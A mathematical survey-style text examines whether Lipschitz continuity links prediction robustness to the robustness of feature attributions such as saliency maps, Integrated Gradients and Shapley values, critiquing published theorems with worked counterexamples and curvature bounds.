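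A recent tutorial, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, starts from the whole vector of scores instead of the gap. If that vector is L-Lipschitz in the l_p norm, the gap can change faster than L, because a perturbation can lower one score while it raises another. The guaranteed radius is then

m / (2^(1/q) · L), with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The extra factor is √2 for the l_2 norm and 2 for the l_∞ norm. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that the gap and the Lipschitz constant alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, also bases its account of certified robustness on this result.

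The guaranteed radius depends only on the ratio of the gap m to the Lipschitz constant L. Dividing every score by ten makes both m and L ten times smaller, which leaves the labels exactly as fragile as before. Brau and colleagues warn that a network with L = 1 can still produce guarantees close to zero unless it is trained to have large gaps. A label can also be stable even when L is large. For example, the score 0.5 + 0.4 sin(1000x) has a Lipschitz constant of 400, so the guaranteed radius at x = 0 is only about 0.001. But the score never falls below 0.1, so if the classifier predicts the positive class for every score above zero, the label never changes.

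The label depends on the gap between two scores, while a saliency map usually explains one score. Adding the same function u(x) to every score leaves the gaps and probabilities unchanged but adds ∇u(x) to every saliency map. A bound on the gap alone therefore does not constrain the saliency map of a score. The argument needs either a bound on the scores themselves or a two-class model with a single score and a threshold at zero, where the score is the gap. The examples below use such a two-class model.

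### Theorem 1 and its proof

In Theorem 1, Wang and colleagues assume that f is Lipschitz with constant L in the l_2 ball of radius ε around x. They conclude that the saliency map is (λ, ε)-locally robust there, with λ = O(L), meaning that λ is at most a fixed multiple of L.

The proof takes the neighbour x* at which the ratio of the change in the gradient to the change in the input is largest, so that this ratio equals λ. By the triangle inequality, the difference between the gradients at x and x* is no longer than the two gradients' lengths added together. Both points lie in the ball, where no gradient is longer than L. Hence

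λ ≤ 2L / ‖x − x*‖₂.

So far the proof is sound, at least for functions with a continuous gradient and a worst neighbour x*. Wang and colleagues then wrongly conclude that λ is proportional to L. They treat ‖x − x*‖₂, the distance to the worst neighbour, as a constant, but it depends on the model and on x, and the theorem does not bound it away from zero. The bound is 2,000L if the worst neighbour is 0.001 away, and 2,000,000L if it is 0.000001 away.

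The worst neighbour may not exist. For a smooth function, the ratio can keep rising as x′ approaches x without reaching its limit at any x′, in which case λ is finite but the bound is infinite.

Wang and colleagues mostly have ReLU networks in mind, and for these the worst neighbour is often just across the nearest border between linear regions. For min(x₁, x₂), where L is 1 everywhere, the bound therefore depends mostly on how close the input is to the diagonal, as λ does.

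The theorem can be read more generously in two ways, but neither supports the argument. First, "proportional" is correct if only the scale of the model changes, since multiplying f by a positive constant multiplies both L and λ by it and leaves x* where it was. But the argument is meant to compare models of different shapes, such as an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, and x* is generally not the same for both. Second, one could rule out neighbours that are too close. Two different images with 256 levels per colour value, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are at least 1/255 apart, which gives λ ≤ 510L. This is an O(L) bound, but it is useless because at the closest possible distance it allows the gradient to change by 2L, and two vectors of length at most L cannot differ by more than that.

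A shorter argument shows that the theorem cannot hold as stated. Brau and colleagues point out that every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention is Lipschitz. If every Lipschitz model had a Lipschitz saliency map, all of these networks would have one. But the gradient of a ReLU network jumps, so no finite λ bounds its rate of change. Sarpong and Commey list Lipschitz stability among the axioms proposed for attributions and note that raw gradients do not satisfy it in practice.

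What L does limit is the total change:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖₂ ≤ 2L for any x′ in the ball.

The max-sensitivity of the saliency map is at most 2L. This bound is useful for reading raw scores in fixed units, because a small L keeps all of them small, but it is of very little use for a rescaled heat map. If g(x) has length L, then −g(x) has the same length and lies exactly 2L away, so the bound allows the map to reverse completely. It also places no limit on cosine distance, top-k overlap or rank correlation.

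The theorem lacks a length scale, a distance over which the gradient must stay roughly the same. A bound on the input Hessian would supply one, but that is a separate condition on the model. Averaging also supplies one. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a Lipschitz constant for SmoothGrad that grows with the largest gradient and shrinks with the noise level σ, so σ provides the length scale that ‖x − x*‖₂ could not.

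### Stable labels with unstable gradients, and the reverse

Consider a model with one feature that predicts the positive class whenever its score is above zero:

f(x) = 0.5 + (a/k) · sin(kx), with a = 0.1 and k = 100.

The function's slope is a · cos(kx), so a sets how steep the function gets and k sets how often the slope changes sign. The score always lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and the label never changes. Even the cautious guarantee m/L covers a distance of 5 from x = 0. But the slope is 0.1 at x = 0 and −0.1 at x = π/100 (about 0.031), and it changes sign 159 times on each side of x = 0 within the guaranteed distance.

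The inequality of Wang and colleagues holds in this example. At x = 0 the worst neighbour is about 0.023 away, the ratio there is 7.2, and the bound is 8.6. At x = 0.0157, where the slope is zero, the ratio rises towards 10 as the neighbour approaches, so there is no worst neighbour and the bound is infinite. But the claim that λ is O(L) fails. If k is raised to 10,000 and a is unchanged, L is still 0.1 and the score moves by only 0.00001 in either direction, but the slope reverses within 0.0003 and λ over the whole line rises from 10 to 1,000. Since k can be arbitrarily large, no fixed multiple of L bounds λ.

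With a single feature, only the sign of the attribution flips, and a heat map of absolute values would not show it. Two features are enough to remove this objection:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.5 + (a/k) · (sin(kx₁) + cos(kx₂)).

The saliency map is (0.1, 0) at the point (0, 0) and (0, −0.1) at the point (0.0157, 0.0157), so a step of length 0.022 moves the whole attribution from one feature to the other. The score is 0.501 at both points.

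The opposite case is the line f(x) = 0.5 + 100x at x = 0. Its slope is 100 everywhere, so λ = 0 and the saliency map is as robust as it could be, but the label changes at x = −0.005. Brau and colleagues make a related point about certification: the distance from an input to a linear classifier's boundary has a simple formula, but if the distances are tiny, the classifier is certifiable without being robust. Such a model doesn't have to look steep. The 10,000 small weights in the earlier example had an l_2 norm of only 1, but tiny changes to every feature added up to a large change in the output.

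The table puts these functions next to two others, all with a score of 0.5 at x = 0.

| Score | L | Guaranteed radius m/L | Nearest label change | Nearest reversal of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 0.1x | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | never |
| 0.5 + 0.001 sin(100x) | 0.1 | 5 | never | 0.031 |
| 0.5 + 100x | 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 | never |
| 0.5 + sin(100x) | 100 | 0.005 | 0.0052 | 0.031 |

Labels and slopes can each be stable or unstable, and all four combinations occur. L determines the guaranteed radius but does not affect the last column.

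Sine waves are artificial, and a well-designed Lipschitz classifier might behave better. The best possible design is a classifier whose score equals the distance to the decision boundary, which Brau and colleagues call a signed distance classifier. Its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, and its guaranteed radius is the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, so no larger radius can be guaranteed.

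The function min(x₁, x₂) is a classifier of this kind wherever both features are positive. The boundary consists of the two axes, and the distance to the nearer axis is the smaller feature. At (1, 1.1) the score is 1, and no l_2 perturbation shorter than 1 changes the label. But a step just longer than 0.07 can cross the diagonal, where the saliency map jumps. This jump is correct, because a different axis is now the nearest part of the boundary. A perfect Lipschitz guarantee therefore fixes the length of the gradient but still allows its direction to change abruptly.

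### Does a robust attribution protect the prediction?

Wang and colleagues also argued in the other direction, from robust attributions to robust predictions. Let G be the largest norm of the loss gradient in the ball. By the triangle inequality again, the loss gradient changes by at most 2G within the ball, so penalizing G should make the saliency map robust. The gradient norm at the training point cannot exceed G, and gradient penalties have a known link to adversarial training, so Wang and colleagues reasoned that penalizing G also makes predictions more robust. They concluded that making attributions more robust can, in theory, make predictions more robust.

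The steps establish only that G gives an upper bound for both properties. The saliency map of the loss changes by at most 2G and, by the mean value theorem, the loss rises by at most εG. Reducing G lowers both bounds. But either quantity can be far below its bound, so we can't infer anything about G or the other quantity from finding that one is small.

The same reasoning applies to the score, with L in place of G. The line 0.5 + 100x has a stable saliency map, but L = 100 and a small change in x can flip its label. A training method that only stabilized attributions would leave this function unchanged, and one that only protected labels would leave 0.5 + 0.001 sin(100x) unchanged. Neither kind of robustness implies the other, although penalizing the largest gradient is a sensible way to pursue both.

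The link to adversarial training comes from Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. To first order, the worst perturbation of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of its gradient. Training on the average of the clean loss and the loss after an attack is therefore roughly the same as adding a penalty:

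ℓ + (ε/2) · ‖∇ℓ‖_q.

For l_2 attacks, this is double-backpropagation, a method from 1991. For l_∞ attacks, the penalty is on the l_1 norm of the gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cautioned that higher-order terms may dominate when the perturbation is not infinitesimal, but in their experiments the first-order term dominated, and the average gradient norm closely tracked adversarial vulnerability.

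They also found that gradient norms differed strikingly between the training and test images, and concluded that gradient properties do not generalize well. This weakens the argument for attributions as well as for predictions, since people mostly want explanations for new inputs.

Another weak spot is the switch from the score to the loss. For a two-class model with the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−f)) on a positive example, the loss gradient is

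∇ℓ = −∇f / (1 + e^f).

At a score of 5, the denominator is about 149, so the norm of the loss gradient is less than 1% of the norm of the score gradient. A network can therefore reduce the penalty just by becoming more confident, while the saliency map of the score, which users would normally see, can remain as unstable as before.

### What adversarial training does about curvature

In a supplement, Wang and colleagues carried the expansion of the loss one step further. With ξ for the eigenvalue of the loss's input Hessian that is largest in absolute value, the rise in the loss is, to second order, at most

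ε · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂ + (ε²/2) · |ξ|.

The second term matters because curvature changes the gradient's direction. If adversarial training kept ξ small, models trained for robust predictions would also have robust saliency maps. Yeh and colleagues worked with a similar bound, with one term for the gradient and one for the Hessian. They suggested that minimizing the adversarial risk can produce classifiers with small, smooth gradients.

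Wang and colleagues were more careful here than in their main text. They observed that adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on the sum of the two terms, which does not guarantee that the sum itself decreases. They also observed that the second-order term contributes very little.

The training objective may penalize curvature only weakly. Suppose training has already reduced the gradient norm to 0.1, the largest eigenvalue is 10, and ε = 0.01. The gradient term is then 0.001 and the curvature term is 0.0005, so removing all of the curvature would lower the bound on the loss by only 0.0005. But the same curvature can change the gradient by ε · |ξ| = 0.1 within the ball, which is as large as the gradient itself.

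For ReLU networks, Wang and colleagues suggested a different route from robust predictions to robust attributions. They pointed to MMR, a training method that pushes the borders of the linear regions away from each training point. The gradient is constant within a region, so moving the borders away enlarges the ball around the point in which the saliency map does not change.

This works because of the size of the region around x, not the Lipschitz constant. Suppose the region contains a ball of radius r centred at x, and the gap between the top two scores is m at x and has gradient w throughout the region. Then the saliency map is constant within distance r of x, and the label cannot change within the smaller of r and m/‖w‖₂. Increasing r therefore helps the attribution whatever the slope, but keeping the label fixed also requires m to be large relative to ‖w‖₂. In 2020, Wang and colleagues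 claimed only that provably robust predictions "may" lead to robust attributions, and added that provable defences did not yet scale to large models.

### The "bridge" in later papers

Citations tend to omit such qualifications. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta had all worked on the 2020 paper. A year later, in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021), they defined prediction and attribution robustness side by side and wrote that recent work had identified Lipschitz continuity as a "bridge" between them. Later in the paper, they described the relation as a close correspondence that earlier studies had demonstrated.

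They needed the correspondence for an argument about decision boundaries. Let x′ be the nearest point on the decision boundary and n the normal vector there, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Their Proposition 1 is that if the saliency map is (λ, ε)-locally robust and x′ lies in the ball, then

‖n − g(x)‖₂ ≤ λ · ‖x − x′‖₂.

If n is the gradient at x′, this is just the definition of local robustness applied to one neighbour. The proposition assumes that the attribution is robust. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta applied it to models trained for robust predictions by relying on the supposed correspondence between prediction robustness and attribution robustness, and inferred that saliency maps on such models should resemble boundary normals.

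They also tested this by comparing each image's saliency map with the gradient at the closest adversarial example that several attacks could find. On CIFAR-10, the l_2 difference was 59.9 for a standard network and 1.23 for an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, it was 8.48 for the standard network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three adversarially trained networks.

These large drops don't show that the direction of the map became more stable. Two maps of length 1 can differ by at most 2, so differences of 59.9 and 8.48 mean that the maps were not scaled to length 1. The raw difference cannot exceed 2L, and adversarial training shortens gradients, at least to first order. We should therefore expect these drops from the part of Theorem 1 that is true, even if the two maps pointed in directions as different as before. Comparing cosine distances would have shown whether the direction also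 became more stable.

Others have put the link more strongly. *Machine Learning Explainability and Robustness* (2021), a tutorial at the data-mining conference KDD, is subtitled "Connected at the Hip" and presents the relationship as synergistic. According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), all findings in the literature indicate that explanation robustness is directly tied to model robustness. The paper calls making the model robust first a natural strategy. "All findings" is too strong, because Ghorbani and colleagues had concluded in 2017 that the directions in which predictions and attributions are most fragile can be orthogonal.

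The claim is better founded for attributions that compare outputs than for those that take gradients. For example, an occlusion score is the difference between two outputs. Each output changes by at most L times the change in the input, so the score is Lipschitz with a constant of at most 2L, and this bound doesn't depend on a worst-neighbour distance. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) pursues this idea for explainers that only query the model. It derives lower bounds on their robustness from the probability that the model satisfies a Lipschitz condition on nearby inputs.

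## What each kind of attribution needs from the model

The stability of occlusion scores and saliency maps depends on different properties of the model. An occlusion score compares two outputs, so it is stable if the output changes slowly with the input, which is the Lipschitz condition. A saliency map is stable if the gradient changes slowly, which requires a Lipschitz gradient and so limits the model's curvature. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) make the same distinction between removal-based and gradient-based methods in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. Integrated gradients (IG) depends on both properties to some extent. Maps built from a transformer's attention weights fit neither group.

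### Saliency maps need low curvature

The input Hessian H is the rate at which the gradient changes, so adding up its effect along the line from x to x + δ gives the whole change:

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) = ∫₀¹ H(x + tδ) δ dt.

A symmetric matrix stretches a vector by at most |ξ|, where ξ is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. If |ξ| is at most Λ everywhere in the l_2 ball of radius ε, then

‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖₂ ≤ Λ · ‖δ‖₂ for every ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε,

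and the saliency map is (Λ, ε)-locally robust. This supplies the length scale that Theorem 1 lacked. For example, if the gradient has length 2 and Λ = 10, a perturbation of length 0.01 changes the gradient by at most 0.1 and turns it by less than 3 degrees.

Wang and colleagues gave a version of this bound as their Theorem 3. It puts the largest change within the ball at ε · |ξ|, using only the Hessian at x. It comes from a first-order Taylor expansion of the gradient, so it is an approximation, not a guarantee. For example, the earlier function 0.5 + 0.001 sin(100x) has second derivative −10 sin(100x), which is zero at x = 0. Theorem 3 therefore predicts a constant slope around that point, but the slope reverses within 0.031. The largest curvature over the whole line gives Λ = 10, which equals the λ found earlier for this function.

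For a logit of a ReLU network, Theorem 3 again predicts no change, because the Hessian is zero inside each linear region. It does not account for the jumps in the gradient at the borders between regions, where no finite Λ applies.

### The geometry of an attribution attack

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, used a more demanding attack than Ghorbani and colleagues did. They chose a target map in advance, then searched for a slightly perturbed image whose map matched the target while all the model's outputs stayed nearly the same. In one case, they gave a picture of a dog the attribution map of a cat. They tested the attack on 100 ImageNet images for each of six attribution methods, with a standard VGG-16 network. The perturbed maps closely resembled the targets for all six methods. No predicted label changed, and the median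 change in the output vector was around 0.001.

The inputs that share one output value form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If a short step along the surface turns the gradient a long way, the surface must bend sharply. Dombrowski and colleagues made this precise with the principal curvatures, which measure how fast the perpendicular direction turns along the surface. Let n(x) be the saliency map rescaled to length 1, and κ the largest principal curvature in absolute value. For two nearby inputs on the same surface,

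‖n(x) − n(x′)‖₂ ≤ κ · (distance from x to x′ along the surface).

For min(x₁, x₂), the inputs that give an output of 1 form two straight edges that meet in a corner at (1, 1). The points (1, 1.1) and (1.1, 1) lie on different edges, 0.14 apart in a straight line and 0.2 apart along the edges. The gradient is constant on each edge and changes direction only at the corner, where the curvature is infinite.

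Replacing ReLU with the Softplus function rounds off such corners:

softplus_β(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + exp(βz)).

Softplus approaches ReLU as β grows. Its slope never exceeds 1 and its second derivative never exceeds β/4, so Dombrowski and colleagues could show that κ is at most β times a constant that depends on the weights. The smoothed version of the minimum is x₁ − softplus_β(x₁ − x₂), and the eigenvalues of its Hessian are at most β/2 in absolute value. The table compares the smoothed function's saliency maps at the same two points as before. The last column is β/2 times the straight-line distance between the points.

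| β | Output at both points | Map at (1, 1.1) | Map at (1.1, 1) | Change in map | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.97 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 1.00 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | 1.41 | 7.07 |

A low β keeps the map stable, but it also changes the function, whose output at β = 1 is 0.36 instead of 1. The map then explains a smoother model than the one that makes the predictions. At β = 1, the map is almost the same as the one SmoothGrad produced with σ = 1. They are similar because, as Dombrowski and colleagues proved for a single ReLU unit, switching to Softplus gives the average gradient over inputs with nearly Gaussian noise.

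They proposed using Softplus only to compute the attribution, and found that β near 1 worked well. The smoothed maps were substantially harder to manipulate, even when the attack targeted the smoothed method directly. The method takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50 of each. It also separates the two kinds of robustness, because the original ReLU network still makes the predictions and remains just as vulnerable to adversarial examples.

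The principal curvatures in the proof are, up to sign, the eigenvalues of the Hessian along the surface divided by the length of the gradient, so the theorem has to assume that the gradient never becomes too short. Suppose the largest of these eigenvalues is 1. With a gradient of length 1, a step of 0.01 turns the saliency map by about 0.6 degrees. With a gradient of length 0.1, the same step turns it by about 6 degrees, although the raw map changes by 0.01 in both cases. This matters for adversarially trained models because shrinking the gradient helps to protect the label but makes the rescaled heat map less stable if the Hessian stays the same.

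### Why small weights help both

In a follow-up, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) dropped the condition that the output stay constant. They integrated the Hessian along an arbitrary path between the two inputs, which gives a bound like the one at the start of this section. They measured the Hessian by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which is never smaller than |ξ|, so the bound is valid but looser.

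They then bounded the Hessian through the network's weights. Suppose a fully connected Softplus network has N layers and every weight matrix has Frobenius norm w. Their theorem becomes

‖H‖_F ≤ (β/4) · (w^(N+1) + w^(N+2) + … + w^(2N)).

For three layers with w = 2, this is 28β. Halving the weights to w = 1 lowers it to 0.75β and also lowers the product of the norms, an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, from 8 to 1.

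Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, therefore lowers upper bounds on both the Lipschitz constant and the curvature, as Lin and colleagues also pointed out. A network can have robust predictions and robust attributions because its weights are small, without either property causing the other. A correlation between the two properties across trained networks would not show whether one causes the other or small weights cause both.

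Dombrowski and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks that reached up to 88% accuracy. Weight decay, Softplus activations and a curvature penalty during training each made saliency maps more stable, and combining them worked best. In these comparisons, however, they perturbed the images with Gaussian noise and did not search for the worst perturbation.

The bound grows without limit as β → ∞, so it does not apply directly to ReLU networks. The researchers derived a separate version for ReLU networks that depends only on the weights, by treating the second derivative of ReLU as an infinitely narrow spike at zero. Smaller weights shrink the jumps at the borders, but they may not limit changes in direction. For example, dividing min(x₁, x₂) by two halves the jump at the diagonal, but the saliency map still turns by 90 degrees there.

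### The curvature of the loss

The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, but the softmax that turns them into probabilities is curved. The loss and the log-probability of a class therefore have a useful Hessian even inside a linear region. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) found a closed form for this Hessian in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*.

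Inside one region, the vector of logits is Wᵀx + c, where each column wᵢ of W is the gradient of one logit. Let p be the vector of predicted probabilities, and y the label as a vector with a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ℓ = W(p − y).

Only p changes with x inside the region. The derivative of p with respect to the logits is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Hence

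H = W (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Wᵀ.

For a direction u of length 1, the curvature uᵀHu is the variance of the slopes wᵢ·u when class i has probability pᵢ. The curvature is high when the model splits its probability between classes whose logits change at very different rates along u. It doesn't depend on the label. The log-probability of a class is minus the loss for that class, so its Hessian is −H, whose eigenvalues have the same magnitudes as those of H.

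Wang and colleagues needed this formula for a training penalty because the Hessian of the logits is zero, so penalizing it would have no effect. They also showed that the non-zero eigenvalues of H come from a matrix with one row and column per class. For CIFAR-10, that matrix is 10 by 10, while H is 3,072 by 3,072.

With two classes, whose probabilities are p and 1 − p, the formula reduces to p(1 − p) · vvᵀ, where v = w₁ − w₂ is the difference between the two logit gradients. The top eigenvalue is

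ξ = p(1 − p) · ‖v‖₂².

At p = 0.5, the curvature is 25 for ‖v‖₂ = 10 and 1 for ‖v‖₂ = 2, so making v five times shorter lowers the curvature by a factor of 25.

Smaller gradients therefore do lower curvature here, which partly repairs the Lipschitz argument. The repair works for any number of classes. Numbers that span a range R have a variance of at most R²/4, so ξ is at most D²/4, where D is the largest distance between any two logit gradients. If every logit is L-Lipschitz, D is at most 2L. As long as the ball stays inside one linear region, the saliency map of the loss then satisfies

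λ ≤ L².

This is a valid version of Theorem 1's claim, with L² in place of a multiple of L. It does not help with the saliency map of a raw logit, which is constant inside a region regardless of L.

The improvement is smaller when we measure the change relative to the map's length. For a two-class model that gives the true class probability p, the loss gradient has length (1 − p) · ‖v‖₂.

| p | ‖v‖₂ | Length of loss gradient | Top eigenvalue | Eigenvalue divided by length |
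|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 9.9 |

In the second row, the curvature is 25 times lower than in the first, but the relative change per unit of distance is only 5 times lower. In the third row, v is as long as in the first, but high confidence reduces the curvature to about the level of the second. The gradient is so short, however, that its relative change is the fastest of the three. The third row also shows why Theorem 3 is not a guarantee. A step of length 0.1 against v lowers p from 0.99 to about 0.973 and increases the gradient from 0.1 to 0.27, a change of 0.17, which exceeds the limit of 0.099 from Theorem 3.

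With two classes, the loss gradient is a multiple of v, so within a region the map changes only in length, as in the toy model s(w·x). With three or more classes, its direction can also change when the probabilities of the rival classes shift relative to one another.

When the input crosses a border, the closed form leaves out most of the change in the gradient. Suppose the gap between the two logits is min(x₁, x₂). At (1, 1.1), p is 0.73 and the top eigenvalue is 0.20, so by Theorem 3 the loss gradient should change by at most 0.03 on the way to (1.1, 1). It instead moves from (−0.27, 0) to (0, −0.27), a change of 0.38. Singla and colleagues ignored the borders because borders have measure zero, so a randomly chosen input almost never lies exactly on one. That is reasonable for a formula at a single input, but robustness compares two inputs, and the line between them can cross many borders.

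### Integrated Gradients also needs a small slope

IG multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, and a perturbation changes both factors. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, worked out the consequences for a one-layer model, f(x) = s(w·x), with a smooth activation function s. Let S₁ be the largest absolute value of its slope s′, and S₂ that of its second derivative s″. For the saliency map, they obtained

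‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ S₂ · ‖w‖₂² · ‖x′ − x‖₂,

and for IG

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ ( S₁ · ‖w‖₂ + ½ · S₂ · ‖w‖₂² · ‖x − b‖₂ ) · ‖x′ − x‖₂.

The first term in the brackets accounts for the change in x − b, which multiplies the average slope. The second accounts for the change in the average slope. It has a factor of ½ because moving the end of the path by δ moves the point a fraction t of the way along it by tδ, and the average of t is ½.

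The slope term separates IG from the saliency map. The line 0.5 + 100x has the same saliency map everywhere, but with a baseline of 0, its IG score is 100x, which doubles from 1 to 2 as x goes from 0.01 to 0.02.

The same two steps work for a deep network with a continuous gradient. If the gradient is no longer than L and the Hessian's eigenvalues are no larger than Λ in the area between the two paths, IG satisfies

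λ ≤ L + ½ · Λ · maxᵢ |xᵢ − bᵢ|.

This version uses the largest difference in a single feature instead of the length of x − b, and the same replacement works in the one-layer bound. The two quantities differ considerably for images. For a white 224 by 224 colour image and a black baseline, with pixel values from 0 to 1, ‖x − b‖₂ is 388 and the largest single difference is 1, although Bhusal and colleagues call the dependence on the baseline distance benign.

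A small slope and low curvature together keep IG scores stable, but low curvature is not always necessary. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, IG gives every feature the change in its own function between the baseline and the input. The gradients along the path add up to this change however much they vary. The earlier function 0.5 + 0.001 · (sin(100x₁) + cos(100x₂)) is such a sum. Its saliency map moved entirely from one feature to the other within a distance of 0.022. Over the same step, from (0, 0) to (0.0157, 0.0157), IG with a baseline of zero changes only from (0, 0) to (0.001, −0.001). Curvature can destabilize IG only through interactions between features, such as the one in min(x₁, x₂).

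Completeness also gives IG a link to predictions that saliency maps lack. IG scores add up to f(x) − f(b), so for a fixed baseline

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₁.

If the scores barely change in the l_1 norm, the output can't change much either. When f is the gap m between the top class and a rival, the rival cannot overtake the top class unless the IG scores change by at least m in total. Here, robust attributions do imply robust predictions, but only for raw scores, because rescaling the map discards their sum.

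### Differences in output need only a Lipschitz model

An occlusion score, as noted earlier, is Lipschitz with a constant of at most 2L. To see which inputs L has to cover, write x₋ᵢ for the input x with feature i set to its baseline value. The score is gᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ), so

|gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x′)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| + |f(x₋ᵢ) − f(x′₋ᵢ)| ≤ 2L · ‖x − x′‖₂.

The last step works because setting a feature to the same value in both inputs cannot move them further apart. L has to be valid for the masked inputs as well as the original ones, so a constant that is valid only in a small ball around x is not enough.

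Baseline Shapley values obey the same bound. Start from the baseline and switch the features to their values in x one at a time, in a random order. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in output when its turn comes. Each such change is a difference between two outputs and varies by at most 2L · ‖x − x′‖₂, and so does their average. Combining all d features gives

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₂ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖₂.

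Lin and colleagues proved that the factor is 2√d for every linear method whose scores always lie between the smallest and largest change that the feature can cause. For RISE, which averages the model's output over random masks that keep feature i, the factor is √d. Since choosing a different method can do little to lower these factors, they concluded that attribution robustness in some sense reduces to model robustness.

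The table gives the smallest λ for three functions from earlier, over all inputs and with a baseline of zero.

| Function | L | λ, saliency map | λ, IG | λ, baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 100x | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 + 0.001 sin(100x) | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| min(x₁, x₂), both positive | 1 | none | none | 0.71 |

For the minimum, both Shapley values equal half the output, so they are (0.5, 0.5) on either side of the diagonal and don't jump. They are also (0.5, 0.5) at (1, 3), where the saliency map and IG are (1, 0). A small change to the second feature would have no effect there, but setting either feature to zero brings the output to zero. The Shapley values are stable because they measure the effect of setting features to zero, which is the same for both features.

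Baseline Shapley values satisfy completeness too, so the inequality between output and scores also applies to them. Together with the bound above, it gives a relation in both directions between global constants:

λ ≤ 2√d · L and L ≤ √d · λ.

For this kind of attribution, Lipschitz continuity links robust scores to a slowly changing output, but the link is weak in high dimensions. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √d is 388, so λ can be anywhere from L/388 to 776L.

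The bound for each feature is also weak at the usual attack sizes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an l_∞ perturbation with ε = 8/255 can have an l_2 length of 12.2 on such an image, so the bound allows each score to change by about 24L. But changing one pixel value by at most 1 changes the output by at most L, so every score lies between −L and L and can't change by more than 2L. The bound is therefore informative only for perturbations with an l_2 length below 1. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that their bounds are often overly conservative because they rely on global properties of the model.

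Some methods remove features by averaging over the values they are likely to take given the remaining features, instead of using a fixed baseline. For these methods, a Lipschitz model is not enough, because a small change in the remaining features also changes the filled-in values, in a way that depends on the data. If the model's outputs are at most B in absolute value, Lin and colleagues showed that the constant L becomes L + 2BM, where M limits how fast the distribution of the missing features can change with the remaining ones. For two standardized Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.99, their formula gives M ≈ 5. With B = 1 and L = 0.1, the constant then rises from 0.1 to about 10. If the features are independent, M is zero and the constant stays at L.

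In their 2023 experiments, networks trained with more weight decay had more stable Shapley values on both a wine-quality dataset and MNIST. This agrees with the theory but does not isolate the effect of the Lipschitz constant, because weight decay also lowers the bound on curvature.

### When the model is Lipschitz only for most inputs

A global Lipschitz constant reflects the steepest place in the whole input space, which real inputs may never come near. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues therefore required the condition only with a certain probability. Draw two inputs from the data and keep the pair if they lie within distance r of each other. The model is probabilistically Lipschitz if

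|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for at least a share 1 − α of such pairs.

They defined the astuteness of an explanation method in the same way, as the share of pairs for which ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ λ · ‖x − x′‖. Their three theorems give lower bounds on astuteness in terms of the first property. In the l_2 norm, the theorems are as follows.

| Method | λ | Share of pairs guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 2√d · L | 1 − β, with β ≥ α |
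| Occlusion, CXPlain and others that remove one feature | 2√d · L | 1 − α |
| RISE | √d · L | all, but only if α = 0 |

The proofs follow the derivation above, and the masked inputs are again the problem. For SHAP, Khan and colleagues assumed that the data distribution includes masked inputs, ideally as a tiny fraction. But a probability that comes almost entirely from complete inputs depends very little on how the model behaves on masked ones. They wrongly claimed that methods that remove one feature need no such assumption. Suppose all the data have both features between 1 and 2, and the model outputs 0 for all of them but sin(1000x₂) when x₁ = 0. The model is constant on the data, so α = 0 for any L. Yet the occlusion score of the first feature is −sin(1000x₂), which changes rapidly with x₂. The theorem holds if the Lipschitz condition covers the masked inputs too.

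In experiments published in 2024, Khan and colleagues trained the same four-layer network with a strong limit on its Lipschitz constant, a weak limit and no limit. With the strong limit, astuteness reached 1 at smaller values of λ for SHAP, RISE and CXPlain. They also estimated the probabilistic Lipschitz property of four kinds of classifier on seven datasets and compared the predicted lower bound on astuteness with the measured value. The measured value was higher in every case, and the average gap ranged from 0.003 to 0.761 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound was often very loose.

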